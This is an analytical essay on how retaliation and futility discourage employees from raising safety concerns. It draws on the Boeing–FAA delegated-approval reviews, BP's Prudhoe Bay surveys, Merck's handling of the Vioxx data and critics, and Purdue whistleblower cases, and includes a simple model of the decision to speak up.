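From May to July 2021, the FAA office that oversees Boeing examined how independent the unit members were. It interviewed 32 Boeing staff, and 35 percent of respondents raised concerns about undue influence. If that percentage refers to the interviews, it represents about 11 people. Even if the 32 were chosen at random, which they may not have been, the true figure could plausibly be from about 20 to 52 percent. The FAA planned to follow up with an anonymous survey of all 1,400 unit members.

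The individual answers are more informative than the percentage. One unit member described meetings where a specialist from the aircraft programme would argue that the unit member's position was flawed and that the FAA didn't need to be involved. "This is something I have to stand up to often," the unit member said. Specialists can reasonably argue the point, and sometimes they will be right. But the unit member has to win the argument every time, because a single loss gives the programme its approval.

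Boeing had already begun to make changes. In 2019 it launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports. In 2021 it separated the administration of the delegated unit from the design engineers, and in 2022 it set up an ombudsperson programme for unit members.

The 24-member expert panel examined whether these changes had worked. Between March 2023 and February 2024, its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys run by Boeing and its unions, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. They concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and furlough ranking. Unit members said that leaders had treated them differently after they raised concerns, and that their assignments had been changed without their asking. Some engineers officially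 had new supervisors but had little or no contact with them and still reported to the old ones.

The FAA's panel also found that managers who set pay and handled discipline might have to investigate safety reports from employees in their own chain of command. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to take safety issues to their managers. They may have done so because they trusted their managers, but the panel couldn't confirm that anyone recorded and resolved these concerns.

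Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel did not publish how many people were afraid, so we can't tell from its findings whether fear had declined since 2021. The panel asked Boeing for figures on what its reforms to the delegated unit had achieved, but Boeing provided none. Boeing responded to the report that it had taken important steps but that "there is more work to do," as Koenig reported in *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report* (2024). The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

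In April 2024 Boeing said that reports through Speak Up had risen 500 percent since January, and described this as progress towards a culture without fear of retaliation, according to Flying's *Boeing Workers Reluctant to Speak Up, FAA Panel Tells Senate*. That may be right, but the door plug blowout in January could by itself have prompted employees to report defects that they would otherwise have let pass.

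Boeing released the figure after three of the panel's members had testified to the Senate. On the same day Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer of ten years, told a Senate subcommittee that airlines should ground more than 1,000 787s. He alleged that workers had taken shortcuts that may have left parts of the fuselage misaligned, and that this could lead to metal fatigue. Boeing replied that extensive testing and heavy maintenance checks of nearly 700 aircraft in service had found "zero evidence of airframe fatigue." Those results are evidence about the aircraft, although fatigue can take many years to appear. They don't show whether an engineer with Salehpour's worries could safely raise them inside Boeing, which was the panel's subject.

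While the panel was still at work, a Boeing employee from outside the delegated unit pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, according to FAA (2025). The unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply. The FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for this and other violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Boeing said that it regretted the door plug accident and was continuing to strengthen its safety culture, according to Ars Technica's *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*. This one incident shows that such pressure continued after the reorganisation, but not how common it is.

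The panel's concern about furloughs is relevant again because Boeing has told its engineers' union that it will send layoff notices on 9 December 2026, as it cuts its commercial aircraft workforce by roughly 5 percent. Boeing would not tell the union whether more cuts would follow, according to Aero Crew News' *Boeing Won’t Say Whether More Commercial Layoffs Will Follow December Round* (2026). Layoffs can discourage objections even if Boeing selects people fairly, because engineers who worry about their ranking have a reason to avoid quarrels with the managers who influence it.

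### Fear and trust at Prudhoe Bay

Years before the 2006 spills, BP had evidence that its Alaskan workers distrusted management. A 2001 company review of the Prudhoe Bay oilfield found a "disconnect" between management's stated commitment to safety and workers' view of it. Many workers believed that managers put short-term budget targets first, according to ProPublica. A panel of experts warned BP that it faced a "fundamental culture of mistrust," the Press Herald reported.

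The lawyers' 2004 report dismissed the claim of data fraud but described a "climate of perceived intimidation and threatened retaliation." The word "perceived" leaves open how much of the intimidation was real. ProPublica's *Years of Internal BP Probes Warned That Neglect Could Lead to Accidents* states the finding more strongly, as a pattern of intimidating workers who raised safety or environmental concerns. According to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, *Internal BP Probes Warned That Neglect Could Lead to Accidents* (2010), BP did not hold executives accountable for the failures described in its internal inquiries, and it promoted some of those executives.

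Workers gave a very different impression in a later survey. In October 2006, as part of an investigation at the oilfield, an investigator anonymously surveyed people who operated and tended wells for BP and its contractors. Of the 105 who replied, 102 believed they could report a concern to their supervisor without fear of retaliation, and 87 had at some point reported one, according to the Alaska Department of Commerce's *Questionnaire Results*. Only eight knew of anyone in the same job who would fear retaliation. The investigator also questioned workers privately. All of them said they could raise concerns, and several were more afraid of staying silent, because they could lose their jobs for failing to report a hazard.

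This is the best evidence in BP's favour, but it has limits. The questionnaire was meant for 203 people, and 98 of them did not reply. The share who feared retaliation could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5 percent, if none of those 98 was afraid, to about 50 percent, if all of them were. The survey also took place seven months after the big spill, when BP had good reason to behave well. And it covered the people who ran the wells, whereas Sneed and others who complained of retaliation inspected pipelines for corrosion.

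The written comments suggest that fear depended on a worker's position. One respondent, who had moved from a contractor to BP, knew of nobody in the same job who feared retaliation, but as a contractor "would definitely answer YES". Another wrote that younger employees were afraid to raise issues during their first-year probation. A third alleged that a supervisor ordered a worker out of a safety meeting for raising a concern, then sent him home, and that the worker never returned.

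The comments also suggest that the cost of the repair mattered. Seventy people said BP resolved their concerns promptly and 19 said it did not. One respondent wrote that BP dealt with most concerns promptly "unless it involves shutting the plant down" or a very costly repair. BP's 2001 review had made replacing gas-leak detectors a priority. Nine years later some of the largest plants still had outdated systems, according to ProPublica's *BP Alaska Facilities Are Still at Risk*. Quite possibly, most workers were comfortable reporting a small leak but some were afraid to report a problem that would cost millions.

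### How one dismissal can silence many people

A simple model shows how this could happen. A worker who knows of a danger speaks up if

p × V > q × C

where p is the chance that speaking will change the decision, V is how much the worker values that change, q is the chance of retaliation, and C is what retaliation would cost the worker.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 engineers all know of the same fault and that each decides separately whether to report it. Each thinks that a report has a 10 percent chance of getting the fault fixed and a 5 percent chance of bringing retaliation. Retaliation would cost an engineer 24 months' pay. The engineers differ in how much they care. Some would give up nothing to have the fault fixed, some would give up as much as 40 months' pay, and the rest are spread evenly in between. An engineer speaks if V is greater than

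q × C / p = 0.05 × 24 / 0.10 = 12 months' pay

Of the 100 engineers, 70 care that much, so 70 speak.

Now suppose the company dismisses someone in another department for reporting a different fault. The engineers hear about it and raise their estimate of the chance of retaliation from 5 to 15 percent. To speak up, an engineer now has to value the repair at more than 36 months' pay, and only 10 do. The dismissal has silenced 60 people who had nothing to do with the dismissed person's case. If it also persuades the engineers that managers are less likely to listen, so that p falls from 10 to 8 percent, nobody speaks up.

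| Situation | Chance of changing the decision (p) | Chance of retaliation (q) | Value needed to speak, in months' pay | Engineers who speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | 10% | 5% | 12 | 70 |
| After the dismissal | 10% | 15% | 36 | 10 |
| After the dismissal, with less hope of being heard | 8% | 15% | 45 | 0 |

One dismissal could reasonably lead employees to triple their estimate, because they seldom hear about the reports that managers handled well. A dismissal is news, so it can make up a large share of what they know. Even if they only doubled their estimate, to 10 percent, the number who speak up would fall from 70 to 40.

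Halving the chance of being heard, from 10 to 5 percent, would have the same effect. A company can therefore silence people without punishing anyone, by ignoring what they tell it. When the FAA surveyed its own staff in late 2019, 34 percent said that fear of retribution was one reason employees did not report safety issues, and 49 percent believed that nobody would address safety concerns or incidents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The two questions are not strictly comparable, but the answers suggest that futility may matter at least as much as fear.

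The model also fits the comments from Alaska. Contractors and probationary employees are easier to dismiss, so q is higher for them. When a repair is expensive, p is lower, and q may be higher too, because the manager has more to lose. Unfortunately, some of the most dangerous faults are also among the most expensive to fix.

Real workers do not make such calculations, and many speak out of a sense of duty whatever the odds. The model also assumes that silence is safe, but the Alaskan workers feared losing their jobs for not reporting. If an engineer who stays silent has a 5 percent chance of the same penalty of 24 months' pay, speaking and silence are equally risky before the dismissal, and practically all 100 engineers speak. After the dismissal, 40 speak, compared with 10 when silence is safe. A rule that punishes people for concealing hazards can therefore offset some of the fear of speaking,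 provided that managers enforce it.

The model is too optimistic in another respect. It treats the chance of retaliation as the same however many people speak, but a manager can dismiss one objector far more easily than 70. Once most engineers have fallen silent, the 10 who would still speak are more exposed than before, and some of them may drop out too. Managers see only the reports, so a manager who receives 10 complaints instead of 70 may conclude that the fault is minor or that someone has already fixed it.

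## How Merck handled the evidence on Vioxx and its critics

At Merck, doubts about Vioxx could stay out of public view without anyone losing a job. The company designed the trials, held the data, wrote the first drafts of some of the papers and paid doctors to lecture on the drug. Doctors elsewhere had few ways to check what Merck told them.

### What Merck's scientists suspected before the drug went on sale

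Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling. COX-1 protects the stomach and helps platelets, the cells that start a blood clot, stick together. Vioxx blocks only COX-2, so Merck expected it to cause fewer ulcers. For the same reason, Vioxx does not restrain clotting, whereas aspirin does and some of the older painkillers may.

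In November 1996 a Merck scientist, Tom Musliner, wrote to colleagues that if the older drugs protected the heart, patients on Vioxx in a planned trial would have more heart attacks than patients on an older drug, even if Vioxx itself was harmless. In early 1997 Merck's scientists discussed by email whether to let patients in the trial take aspirin, according to testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). If they did, Vioxx might lose its advantage for the stomach. If they didn't, one scientist wrote, heart attacks among the Vioxx patients might "kill the drug." The scientists also considered leaving out people with heart problems, so that a difference between the drugs "would not be evident," according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*.

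Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, later said that in 1996 nobody even had a theory that Vioxx could harm the heart, and that the scientists expected only that the older drugs would protect it. His account fits Musliner's memo, but it doesn't explain why anyone wanted a trial that would not show the difference.

In 1997 Garret FitzGerald of the University of Pennsylvania found, in a study that Merck funded, that Vioxx interfered with a substance that relaxes blood vessels and keeps platelets from clumping, which meant that the drug itself might cause clots. FitzGerald showed Merck the results before publishing them. He then had to resist pressure to soften his conclusion and leave out other researchers' supporting evidence, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*. Merck followed up on the finding but did not invite him to help. Gilmartin pointed out that Merck had published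 research raising the possibility of clots and had given it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

In 1998 Doug Watson, another Merck scientist, compared patients on Vioxx with people in other Merck trials who were taking no drug. Women on Vioxx had more than twice the rate of serious heart problems. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable because the patients may differ, but the result was a reason to look further. An outside doctor who reviewed Merck's documents for the Senate committee did not know of Watson's analysis ever being published.

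The FDA's reviewer also noticed that in Merck's short trials, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on placebo. With only one event in the placebo group, the difference could easily be chance, and the reviewer wrote that the FDA would need a larger database to settle the question. The FDA approved Vioxx anyway in May 1999, after a six-month priority review.

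### The VIGOR trial

By then Merck had begun a much larger trial, VIGOR, to find out whether Vioxx prevented serious stomach problems. It enrolled 8,076 people aged 40 or over with rheumatoid arthritis. Of these, 4,047 took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and 4,029 took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Merck followed them for eight months on average.

The trial excluded people with recent heart disease and people taking aspirin. Merck had a good reason to exclude aspirin users, because aspirin causes bleeding and would have made the comparison less clear. It also had a good reason not to use a placebo, which would have left people in pain for months. But the resulting trial was poorly suited to measuring harm to the heart, though it could readily detect a benefit for the stomach.

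It found both. The rates below are per 100 patient-years, a patient-year being one patient taking the drug for one year.

| Outcome in VIGOR | Vioxx | Naproxen | Relative risk | Difference per 1,000 patients treated for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.74 | 0.15 | 5.0 | 6 more on Vioxx |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.9 | 6 more on Vioxx |
| Serious ulcers, bleeding and similar events | 2.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 24 fewer on Vioxx |

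The relative risk is one rate divided by the other. For heart attacks it is 0.74 / 0.15, or about 5. The absolute difference is one rate minus the other, which gives 0.59 per 100 patient-years, or about 6 extra heart attacks for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. Both figures describe the same 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. (Witnesses at the Senate hearing spoke of a 500 percent increase, but a fivefold rate is an increase of 400 percent.)

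Patients need absolute figures to weigh the drug's benefit against its harm. For 1,000 patients like those in VIGOR, Vioxx prevented 24 stomach events, about 8 of them severe, and added 6 heart attacks. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the Senate committee that stomach events seldom kill, but about a quarter of heart attacks do. Some patients might still have chosen the drug. About equal numbers of patients died in VIGOR's two groups, according to the FDA.

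The trade-off between stomach benefit and heart risk was probably worse for patients with weaker hearts. In one later study, 42 percent of people taking Vioxx had a history of major cardiovascular disease, and heart attacks among naproxen users were about eight times as common as among patients who would have qualified for VIGOR. That implies about 12 heart attacks a year per 1,000 patients on naproxen. Vioxx would add 12 more if it doubled that rate, and 48 more at VIGOR's fivefold ratio. Both figures are extrapolations, since VIGOR used a high dose and the stomach benefit might also differ in such patients. A trial of low-risk patients can therefore make a drug look safer than it will be in use.

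### The naproxen explanation and the three missing heart attacks

Edward Scolnick, who ran Merck's research laboratories, saw the results in March 2000. He wrote to colleagues that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and called them "mechanism-based," meaning they came from the way Vioxx worked. He also wanted more data before presenting the results publicly. He later said in a deposition that he had worried about the drug's safety for the heart, but had also been upset when the FDA pressed for warnings (Insurance Journal, *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA*, 2005).

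Merck announced the results that month and publicly explained them by saying that naproxen had protected the heart. It had some evidence for this. A laboratory study had shown that naproxen, taken twice a day, inhibits platelets much as aspirin does. Merck also found no more cardiovascular events on Vioxx than on placebo in two trials of people with Alzheimer's disease or memory impairment.

Naproxen could account for part of the fivefold gap in heart attacks, but probably not all of it. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents roughly 20 to 35 percent. If naproxen matched aspirin at its best and Vioxx had no effect on heart attacks, the relative risk would be 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5. That is below the 95 percent confidence interval for heart attacks in VIGOR, which ran from 1.68 to 20.13 and is roughly the range of values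 compatible with the data.

The VIGOR paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, left out three heart attacks, all among patients on Vioxx. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), gives the figures with and without them. Without the three, there were 17 heart attacks on Vioxx instead of 20, the relative risk was 4.25, and the confidence interval ran from 1.39 to 17.37. Because that interval includes 1.5, the naproxen explanation was just about tenable on the published data, but it was harder to defend on the full data.

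The omission also affected the paper's suggestion that the extra risk lay with patients whose medical history called for aspirin, which the trial did not let them take. All three missing heart attacks were in the other, much larger group, and including them raised that group's relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00. The result for that group was still not statistically significant, but the editors thought the contrast between the groups was misleading.

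The journal's editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA published the full data, but had assumed they came to light too late to be included in the paper. Then lawyers suing Merck obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000, which showed that at least two of the authors had known about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication. Someone had also deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

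The authors insisted that no correction was needed, according to the Pink Sheet's *VIGORous Debate Continues In NEJM Over Propriety Of Merck’s Vioxx Study*. Thomas Schnitzer, a doctor, defended the omission in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader*, arguing that the additional events fell outside the study as planned. A fixed cut-off is normal because it stops researchers from choosing a convenient date, but the authors could still have mentioned the later events separately. Schnitzer also said that the investigators outside Merck learned of these events only six months after publication. If so, the academic authors had put their names to a paper without seeing all the evidence on its most important safety question.

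Merck went further in 2001 by issuing a press release confirming a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" for Vioxx. The FDA called the claim "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter that September. Gilmartin said the agency had required no action on the release. In April 2002 Merck added the heart attacks to the drug's label, two years after seeing them. The information went under "Precautions," although the FDA's cardiology reviewer had recommended the more prominent "Warnings." Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, agreed that the label change had taken much longer than usual, but said that Merck was supplying more data in the meantime.

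### Who wrote the papers, and which deaths they reported

In April 2008, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published two studies based on documents from lawsuits against Merck. One concerned guest authorship, in which an academic is named as the author of work largely written by someone else. Merck had its employees or paid consultants write several Vioxx studies that named outside physicians as lead authors, as summarised in KFF Health News' *Sen. Grassley Sends Letter To Merck Requesting Explanation of Recent JAMA Reports*. JAMA had itself published a Vioxx paper that came from a commercial writing firm, though its editors, DeAngelis and Fontanarosa (2008), noted that the published version disclosed Merck's sponsorship.

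Readers take an academic's name on a paper as a sign that someone independent has examined the data. A company can still write an accurate paper, and a lead author can check it properly. Jeffrey Lisse, first author of a 2003 paper on Merck's ADVANTAGE trial, said that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial and wrote the initial paper, which he then edited. Asked about a patient's death that Merck staff had debated among themselves, he said he "went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me," according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*.

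In 2000 a Merck scientist concluded that Vioxx had probably caused the death of a 73-year-old patient, and a colleague repeatedly urged him to change his view "so that we don't raise concerns." Merck gave the cause of her death as "unknown" in its reports to the FDA and in the 2003 paper, according to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*. Merck thus dealt with internal dissent by changing a single entry. The stated reason for the change, to avoid raising concerns, had no bearing on why the woman died, although doctors often disagree about the cause of a sudden death and one case could not have settled whether Vioxx was dangerous.

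The other JAMA study, by Psaty and Richard Kronmal, examined the Alzheimer's trials. In April 2001 Merck pooled the deaths in two of them, counting every patient in their originally assigned group, and found significantly more deaths on Vioxx than on placebo. Merck did not give the FDA this analysis or publish it promptly. The two published papers reported the deaths without testing whether the difference was statistically significant, and described Vioxx as "well tolerated," according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*. Meanwhile, Merck cited its Alzheimer's trials as evidence that Vioxx was safe for the heart. A drug can leave cardiovascular events unchanged while total deaths rise, even by chance, but doctors needed both findings to judge for themselves.

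### Gurkirpal Singh, James Fries and other critics

Gurkirpal Singh, a rheumatologist at Stanford University, was one of Merck's paid speakers. He gave 40 lectures in seven months in 1999, for up to $2,500 each, according to an NPR report (Prakash, 2005). Singh favoured the new drugs until he saw the VIGOR results. He then repeatedly asked Merck for its data on high blood pressure and heart failure. When he didn't get them, he added a slide of a man hiding under a blanket to his talks, to represent the missing data.

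Merck cancelled many of Singh's lectures. Singh told the Senate committee he was also warned that if he persisted, Louis Sherwood, a Merck senior vice president with wide contacts in universities, could make his life "very difficult." Sherwood telephoned Singh's superiors at Stanford. Prakash reported that one of them, James Fries, felt threatened by the call. Merck was also a significant source of research money for Stanford, according to Farsetta, who summarised the documents behind the NPR story.

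Merck was entitled to stop hiring a speaker whose talks it thought inaccurate. Complaining to his employer was more serious because it threatened a career that did not depend on Merck's fees. It also involved people who had said nothing about Vioxx but might lose research funding.

On 9 January 2001 Fries wrote to Gilmartin. He accused Merck of trying to "systematically downplay" unusual side effects of Vioxx, and said its employees had attacked researchers who raised them, according to *Doc Critical of Merck*. Singh said that Gilmartin acted immediately, that the threats stopped, and that Merck's scientists answered his requests promptly from then on.

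Singh was probably not the only target. Merck pressed some of the doctors who questioned Vioxx through their deans and department heads, often hinting at a loss of funding, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. Its sales and marketing staff also identified doctors they considered anti-Vioxx and proposed tactics for winning them over. An inquiry commissioned by Merck's board later listed some of these tactics, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Merck Did Nothing Wrong, Martin Report Says*. The pressure through deans and department heads is better evidence of intimidation than the proposed tactics, because companies routinely try to persuade sceptical customers and a proposal doesn't show what happened to a particular doctor.

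### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Only a trial against placebo could show whether the heart attacks came from Vioxx. Merck considered such a trial to measure cardiovascular risk but did not run it. A slide prepared for senior executives said there was "no compelling marketing need for such a study," according to a *New York Times* report that Singh quoted to the senators. When observational studies linked Vioxx to heart attacks, Merck replied that only randomised trials could settle the matter. The article *Failing the Public Health* asked how anyone would learn the truth if Merck would not start such a trial and the FDA did not request one.

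Merck replied that it could get the information from placebo trials with other purposes. It arranged to analyse cardiovascular events across three of them, covering about 24,000 patients. One of these, APPROVe, tested whether 25 mg of Vioxx a day would prevent growths in the colon. It had begun enrolling patients in February 2000, a month before Merck saw the VIGOR results, so a new trial might not have given an answer much sooner. But a trial designed to study cardiovascular risk could have included more of the patients at greatest risk.

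On 23 September 2004 the outside board monitoring the APPROVe trial told Merck that patients on Vioxx were having about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on placebo. A week later Merck announced that it was withdrawing the drug. This time naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison was with placebo, and the dose was one that patients commonly took. Merck said that the risk appeared only after 18 months of use. Psaty thought the data were too limited to show when the risk began, and Singh pointed out that in VIGOR the groups had started to diverge after about six weeks.

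### David Graham's dispute inside the FDA

David Graham had worked on drug safety at the FDA for more than 15 years when he began studying Vioxx, after the VIGOR paper appeared. He was concerned that VIGOR had tested only the high dose, while most patients took less. He and his colleagues spent almost three years working with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente to compare heart attacks among people taking different painkillers. Compared with people on Celebrex, the rival drug, those on the usual doses of Vioxx had about 1.5 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and those on high doses had 3.7 times the risk.

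In August 2004 Graham showed his superiors a poster for a conference in France. It concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose of Vioxx. Graham told the Senate committee that they pressed him to change this conclusion, and that one manager wanted to bar him from presenting the poster. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested that he change the conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. Graham softened it because he believed that otherwise "there would be no way on earth" the data would come out.

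The FDA said that reviewers had raised legitimate questions about Graham's methods, that the label already advised against long-term use of the high dose, and that he had changed his conclusions voluntarily. The agency had helped fund the study and paid for his trip. Reviewers were right to ask about the study's design, which had a real weakness. Patients had not received their drugs at random, and the 23 heart attack risk factors on which his team collected data did not include obesity. But by Graham's description of the director's email, the director judged the conclusion by whether it matched existing policy.

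Graham blamed the structure of the FDA. The Office of New Drugs both approved drugs and decided what to do if they later proved dangerous, so its staff had to judge their own earlier decisions. Graham's office could find a problem but had no power to act on it. Kweder disputed this and described close cooperation between the offices, though she did not object to making drug safety independent. Graham's managers had no sales to protect, but like Boeing's managers, they had to decide whether to accept evidence that would reopen a matter they considered closed.

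Graham said a manager in his own office called his study "a scientific rumor" on 22 September 2004. Eight days later, Merck withdrew Vioxx. Gilmartin said the study had played no part in the decision.

At the Senate hearing in November, Graham said the FDA had left the country "virtually defenseless" against another Vioxx. He estimated that the drug had caused heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths in 88,000 to 139,000 Americans, by applying the risks in Merck's trials to everyone who had taken it. Kweder objected that this was a mathematical model, not a count of real deaths. The estimate depends on the trial results holding for ordinary patients, and Graham's own study implied a figure of nearly 28,000.

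The night before Graham testified, the FDA's acting head called him a maverick who ignored the agency's rules. The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, said this looked like an attempt to intimidate a witness and warned the agency that the committee would protect him. Managers were also withholding permission for Graham to publish a paper that a journal had already accepted, though the research appeared in 2005. Graham told the senators that he did not want to leave for a better-paid career as an expert witness. The FDA promised a formal procedure for scientific disagreements, in which a panel would have 30 days to review a disputed decision.

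### Merck's defence and the Martin report

Gilmartin told the senators that Merck had studied Vioxx extensively before and after approval and had disclosed its results promptly. Until APPROVe, he said, randomised trials had shown no difference in cardiovascular events between Vioxx and placebo, or between Vioxx and painkillers other than naproxen. By then Merck had data on 28,000 patients. He argued that Merck discovered the risk only because it kept looking, and that it withdrew Vioxx when it could have kept selling it with a new label. He said his wife had taken the drug until the day it was withdrawn. He also stressed the drug's benefit, citing an estimated 15,000 American deaths a year from bleeding associated with the older painkillers. Kweder said she thought Merck had acted responsibly.

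Merck's board then paid for an inquiry by John Martin, a former federal judge at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. It took 20 months and cost $21 million, according to *Merck Inquiry Backs Conduct Over Vioxx* (Berenson, 2006). Merck announced in September 2006 that the report, which ran to more than 1,700 pages with its appendices, had found that senior management "acted with integrity." Martin found "no basis" for the claim that executives had knowingly endangered patients to protect profits. But he criticised "poor judgment and errors," including public statements that played down the danger, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. He blamed the sales side for much of what had gone wrong.

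Martin worked for a board facing thousands of lawsuits. A securities lawyer not involved in the lawsuits said of such work, "We're not paid to be impartial," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. Claims Journal (2006) reported that nobody had directly asked Martin's team about conflicts of interest with Merck, although a partner said professional ethics would have required the team to raise any. But the director who led the board's committee said Martin had produced unfavourable findings in an earlier corporate inquiry.

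The evidence on the most serious charge fits Martin's conclusion fairly well. The email from Scolnick, Merck's head of research, shows that he suspected Vioxx but not that he had proof, and the placebo data Merck examined afterwards seemed reassuring. Executives who were sure that Vioxx caused heart attacks would have had little reason to keep running placebo trials that could expose it.

The claim of prompt disclosure is less well supported. Merck did announce the main VIGOR result within weeks and gave the FDA the full data. But the journal article omitted heart attacks that some of its authors knew about, and Merck held back its analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. Grassley also cited a Merck-sponsored observational study that had found a 35 percent higher risk of acute cardiac events on Vioxx. Merck had the result by November 2003, according to the study's researchers, but had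 not published it when it withdrew the drug. Gilmartin told the senators that he did not know what the study had found.

The sales side was not solely to blame for the treatment of critics, because a senior vice president made the call to Stanford. Gilmartin stopped the threats against Singh, but only after Fries wrote to him directly.

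## How Purdue insiders met dismissal, lawsuits and sealed records

Merck could keep its doubts about Vioxx private because it held the data. Purdue's sales staff heard about the abuse of OxyContin directly from doctors, but an insider who wanted to disclose this publicly faced contracts, court orders and the cost of a lawsuit. Some insiders also had weak legal claims.

### How contracts and court orders keep information private

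In a confidentiality agreement, an employee promises not to reveal the company's information. If the employee breaks the promise, the company can sue for damages or ask a judge to order the employee to stay silent. But courts refuse to enforce the promise if doing so would harm a public policy that outweighs the interest in enforcing it. An appeals judge, Agee (2010), applied this test in *United States ex rel. Mark Rad v. Purdue Pharma L.P*. A promise not to report a crime to the authorities will usually fail the test, and a private contract does not excuse anyone from a grand jury subpoena. An employee who talks to a newspaper has much less protection.

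Departing employees often sign a release, a promise to give up legal claims, in return for severance pay. The release doesn't stop them from talking, but it does stop them from bringing a lawsuit that would force the company to produce its documents.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A company's privilege belongs to the company, so an employee cannot waive it. It can cover a memo that a secretary writes to help the company's lawyer give advice. But it doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a sales representative who saw a doctor selling prescriptions can testify about what she saw, even if she also told the company's lawyer.

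Courts also refuse attorney-client privilege when a client used a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. In Purdue's bankruptcy, a committee of creditors asked the judge to make Purdue hand over documents the company called privileged, or to read them in private and decide whether they were. The Ad Hoc Group of Non-Consenting States supported the request.

In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other its relevant documents, but a judge can issue a protective order that limits their use to the case. The public can usually see whatever the parties present at an open trial, and a judge needs a good reason to seal a court record. If the parties settle before trial, most of the documents may never become public. Even a state government can find it hard to make such documents public. In January 2019, Massachusetts, which was suing Purdue, had to challenge every remaining redaction before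 a court-appointed official, while lawyers for two of the defendants contacted the state separately about redactions, according to *Mass AGO Pre Hearing Memo and Exhibits* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2019).

### The legal secretary's memo

A legal secretary at Purdue told federal prosecutors about an internal memo on OxyContin, according to The Cinemaholic's article *Painkiller*, about the real people behind a Netflix series. People trying to discredit her brought up her history of addiction and her use of other drugs, and portrayed her as a disgruntled former employee. She was due to testify before a grand jury in Abingdon, Virginia, but disappeared the evening before. Her lawyer found her in an emergency room, begging for painkillers.

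This account comes from an entertainment site and does not establish that Purdue dismissed her because of the memo. A lawyer could fairly have asked a witness about drug use that might have affected her memory, but investigators could check the memo's contents against other evidence. The prosecution ended in guilty pleas, so no jury considered the memo or heard from her.

An email from Howard Udell, Purdue's general counsel, is better evidence that the company's legal department knew about the abuse. In early 1999 he wrote to another company official that Purdue had "picked up references to abuse of our opioid products on the internet" (Advisory Board, 2018). Prosecutors had the email, so they could show what Udell knew without the secretary's testimony.

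### Karen White's dismissal

Purdue dismissed Karen White, a sales representative from Lakeland, Florida, on 12 August 2002. She sued, alleging that she was fired for refusing to push doctors to prescribe high doses of OxyContin. Purdue said its marketing was legal and her sales were poor. Its lawyer said that the company had spent four and a half years trying to improve her performance but that she had not kept up with national averages (Tampa Tribune, *OxyContin's Maker Cleared In Suit Over Sales Tactics*, 2005).

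The two explanations overlap, since a representative who won't promote high doses will probably sell less. Purdue's lawyer told the jury that White lost her job partly over "a personal disagreement with promoting the drug in an entirely legal way." So Purdue did not really deny that her objection played a part, but argued that the law did not protect it.

Florida's private-sector whistleblower law protects an employee who objects to a practice that "is in violation of a law, rule, or regulation." White argued that she needed only a reasonable, good-faith belief that Purdue was breaking the law. Before the trial, Magistrate Judge Scriven ruled that she had to prove an actual violation (*White v. Purdue Pharma, Inc*, 2005).

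Scriven relied mainly on the word "is." Florida's separate law for the public sector also covers a "suspected violation," so the legislature could have written the same thing here. She also thought White's reading would be unfair to employers, because a company acting legally would have to either let an employee refuse part of the job or dismiss the employee and defend a lawsuit. A Florida court had earlier applied the same wording to deny protection to someone dismissed for threatening to disclose deliberate falsification of the news, because the federal policy against it was not a "law, rule or regulation."

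The jury found for Purdue on 8 February 2005, 13 days after the ruling. Several jurors declined to talk to a reporter, so it is unclear whether they thought the marketing was legal or thought Purdue had not fired White for objecting to it. Purdue said the verdict "vindicates Purdue Pharma." The dismissal stood legally because White had not proved her case, but the verdict did not establish that Purdue's marketing was honest.

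Purdue's 2007 guilty plea would not necessarily have helped White. It covered false claims about addiction and abuse up to mid-2001, while she had objected to the promotion of high doses. But the plea does show how difficult her task was. She had to prove a violation in early 2005 with one lawyer, while federal prosecutors, who had been collecting documents since 2002, needed until 2007 to establish that Purdue had broken the law.

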